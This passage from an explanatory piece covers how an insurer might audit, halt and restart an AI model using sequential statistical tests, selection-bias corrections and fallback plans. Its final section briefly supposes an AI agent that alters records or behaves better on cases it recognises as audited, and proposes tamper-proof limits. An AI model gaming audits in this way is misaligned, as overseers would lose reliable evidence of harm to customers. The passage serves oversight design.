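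As with the readmission model, though, an average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose 5% of questions are about existing medical conditions, and the assistant makes harmful errors in 15% of those answers and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1.2%, which is below the 2% limit, so the evidence tends to shrink. Zhou and colleagues' tests let auditors choose what to check next based on what they have found, without raising the false alarm rate. An auditor who suspected the medical questions and bet on a rate of 15% against the 2% limit would need only about 20 of them on average.

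Passing a targeted audit means much less than failing one, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can, in the long run, certify the system as a whole if the auditor's method would eventually find any sizeable group with poor results. A handful of test questions that staff happened to think of wouldn't meet that condition. The insurer therefore needs both kinds of audit. It also needs to record their results separately, because cases that auditors picked for being suspicious would distort the average.

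### Why surviving versions look better than they are

The insurer will probably update the assistant often, and the shutoff rule then affects which readings the insurer sees. Suppose it tries many versions, all with a true harm rate of 2%, audits 500 answers from each and retires any version with a reading above 2%. About 58% of the versions would pass, all by luck, with an average reading of about 1.6%. About one in nine versions with a true rate of 3% would also pass, with an average reading of about 1.8%.

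Choosing the best version has a stronger effect. If the insurer tries 20 versions that each have a true rate of 2% and keeps the one with the lowest reading, that reading will average about 0.9%. The insurer might think it had more than halved the harm, even though the true rate was still 2%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by letting people vote on pairs of answers. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4. To show how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of another model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places.

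The remedy is to collect fresh data after each decision. If the insurer audits 500 new answers from a surviving version, the reading will average 2% again. But if the insurer then uses that reading to decide whether to keep the version, it is no longer a fair estimate for the versions that survive, and the insurer needs another batch of answers.

Developers often reuse one fixed test set instead of collecting fresh data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a safer way to do this. The method compares a result from the training data with the same result from the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst sees the test-set result with random noise added. Each check reveals so little about the test set that the analyst can run many of them without fitting later choices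 to its quirks. Using fresh data is simpler for an assistant that answers 1,000 new questions a day.

Fresh data has to mean observed outcomes. The insurer should not instead train a model to estimate how many errors each version would have made on old questions and choose the version with the lowest estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this approach in a simulation of matching refugees to cities. They designed the simulation so that no way of matching could improve on random assignment, yet the usual evaluation showed employment gains of about 60%.

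Splitting the data, so that one model chooses the policy and another evaluates it, doesn't reliably prevent this. Both models can make the same systematic mistakes, such as pulling their estimates towards the average where data are scarce, and those mistakes make the chosen policy look better than it is. Of 55 papers in a leading management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two relied on modelled outcomes. Refugee matching may still produce real gains. After seeing the criticism, one of the original research teams produced new estimates without modelled outcomes.

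### What happens after an alarm

The insurer can now use complaints as an early warning, since they arrive quickly but can understate harm, and base the shutoff on the audit, which is slower but harder to influence. This makes false alarms at 1.2% much less disruptive.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Weekly complaints above 1.2% | Auditors check 100 answers a day instead of 50 |
| Audit evidence reaches 5 | Advisers take over the largest claims |
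| Audit evidence reaches 20 | Advisers take over all questions |
| Five sampled cases still unchecked after three days | Advisers take over all questions |

As with trading halts, the stages should be far enough apart to leave time to act between them. At a true rate of 2%, the evidence takes about 350 cases to grow from 5 to 20, or three and a half days at 100 audits a day.

The last row treats missing data as an alarm. Suppose the auditors pick 800 answers, check 780 and find ten harmful errors, a rate of 1.3%. If all 20 missing answers were harmful, the rate would be 3.75%. Records can go missing because of a software fault or because the worst cases are the hardest to reconstruct. Each missing case counted as harmful would double the evidence, so five in a row would multiply it by 32. Allowing three days gives staff time to find the records before missing cases are counted as harmful.

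A shutoff also needs a safe fallback. If the advisers can answer only 400 questions a day, the other 600 customers will wait, and some may miss a deadline for their claim. If the advisers make harmful errors in 3% of their answers, switching to them increases the harm. The insurer should audit the advisers in the same way and rehearse the switch in advance. An earlier version of the assistant would be quicker to bring in, but it may have the same fault.

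Feng and colleagues describe a quality assurance team that investigates alerts and decides how to fix the problem. At the insurer, only this team should be allowed to restart the assistant, and the team should not report to the managers who run it. Those managers know the system best and can help repair it, but they also lose the most while it is off.

To decide on a restart, the team can reverse the bet and test a rate of 2% against 1%. Each harmless answer now multiplies the evidence by about 1.01, and each harmful error halves it. If the version's true rate is 1%, the evidence takes about 960 cases on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 2%, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To collect these cases during the shutoff, auditors can grade answers that the assistant drafts but customers never see.

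But if the managers submit ten bad versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. The team therefore has to count the attempts and raise the threshold for passing, for example to 200 for a series of ten. Drafts that customers never see also can't show how customers respond to the assistant, so it should restart with perhaps a tenth of the questions while the audit continues.

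### Automatic or discretionary shutoff

An automatic shutoff acts without waiting for a manager to accept bad news, but it cannot take circumstances into account as a manager can. For example, a manager may know that a wave of complaints came from a billing fault unrelated to the assistant.

Suppose four of the ten alarms in a year are real, and each false alarm costs the insurer $20,000 in extra work for advisers. An automatic rule stops the assistant all ten times, so false alarms cost $120,000. Managers with discretion correctly dismiss five of the six false alarms, which saves $100,000, but they also dismiss a real one. The assistant then runs for another 30 days with a harm rate of 4%, compared with 1% for the advisers, causing 900 more harmful errors. If each error costs a customer more than about $111, the automatic rule is better.

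Discretion also gives managers a reason to wait. A manager who stops a system that turns out to be sound has to explain the lost money, but one who waits can say that the evidence was unclear. The insurer could therefore let staff stop the assistant before the threshold is reached but not keep it running afterwards. A short period for proving an alarm false, like OpenAI's 30 minutes, would do little harm here, since the audit already takes weeks to raise an alarm.

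An automatic stop is less suitable when the shutoff itself can hurt people, as it might if a hospital had no other way to detect a dangerous infection. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix that sets the strength of a model's influence on its surroundings against the severity of the consequences, to help organisations decide how much to leave to algorithms and how much to people. For the insurer, an automatic stop and a discretionary restart seem best, because trained advisers can take over and a few days without the assistant would do little damage.

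### When no margin is enough

The insurer could set a margin because its pilot gave a largest plausible bias. That gets harder as the assistant becomes more influential. Rodemann and colleagues prove a limit on how far a sample of people can move away from its original state when a model's predictions affect them and the developer keeps retraining on the results. The distance is at most

D × (m/n)^(1/p) × (kᵀ − 1)/(k − 1).

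Here n is the number of people in the sample, m is the largest number who change in any one round, and T is the number of rounds. D is the largest possible distance between two data points, and p determines how the calculation averages distances. The factor k combines how strongly the data respond to the model with how strongly the model responds to the data. After five rounds, the last fraction is about 1.9 if k is 0.5 and about 13.2 if k is 1.5.

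There is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the data become less informative about what would happen elsewhere as the share of people who respond to the predictions (m/n) rises. A larger sample helps only if that share gets smaller.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. A job centre predicts who will stay unemployed and offers those people training, which helps some of them find work and so changes the outcomes it learns from. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, the records of 1,816 (about 3%) changed within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on this sample by no more than 0.3. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of that 0.3, and people's responses for 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that always predicts a 50% chance has a loss of only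 0.69. It also got weaker in a simulation as the job centre offered training to more people.

The initial model has the tightest guarantee for predictions about new people. Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping it and using the changes seen in later rounds to estimate how the wider population would respond. The insurer could likewise keep its pilot version and the audited pilot data for comparison. It could also send questions from a randomised holdout of customers to advisers.

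These guarantees all depend on knowing how large the effect can be. If complaints could understate harm by 80%, the insurer's threshold would have to be 0.4%, and at 95% it would be 0.1%. A sound assistant with a true rate of 1% would exceed either threshold if customers reported everything. If the assistant could hide any amount of harm, the threshold would fall to zero. Even a month without complaints would then be compatible with any rate of harm, so the only safe rule based on that metric would be never to switch the assistant on.

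Lowering the threshold or taking a larger sample cannot establish a limit on the bias in the readings. The pilot could establish one because advisers checked the answers independently. If an AI agent can alter the original records, or recognise which cases the auditors will check and behave better in those, the bias in the audit may be unlimited, like the bias in the complaints.

The insurer then has to restrict what the assistant can do. If the assistant answers at most 1,000 questions a day, and only about claims worth up to $200, its wrong answers can cost customers at most $200,000 in claims a day, whatever the readings are. The insurer has to enforce both restrictions with software that the assistant cannot change.
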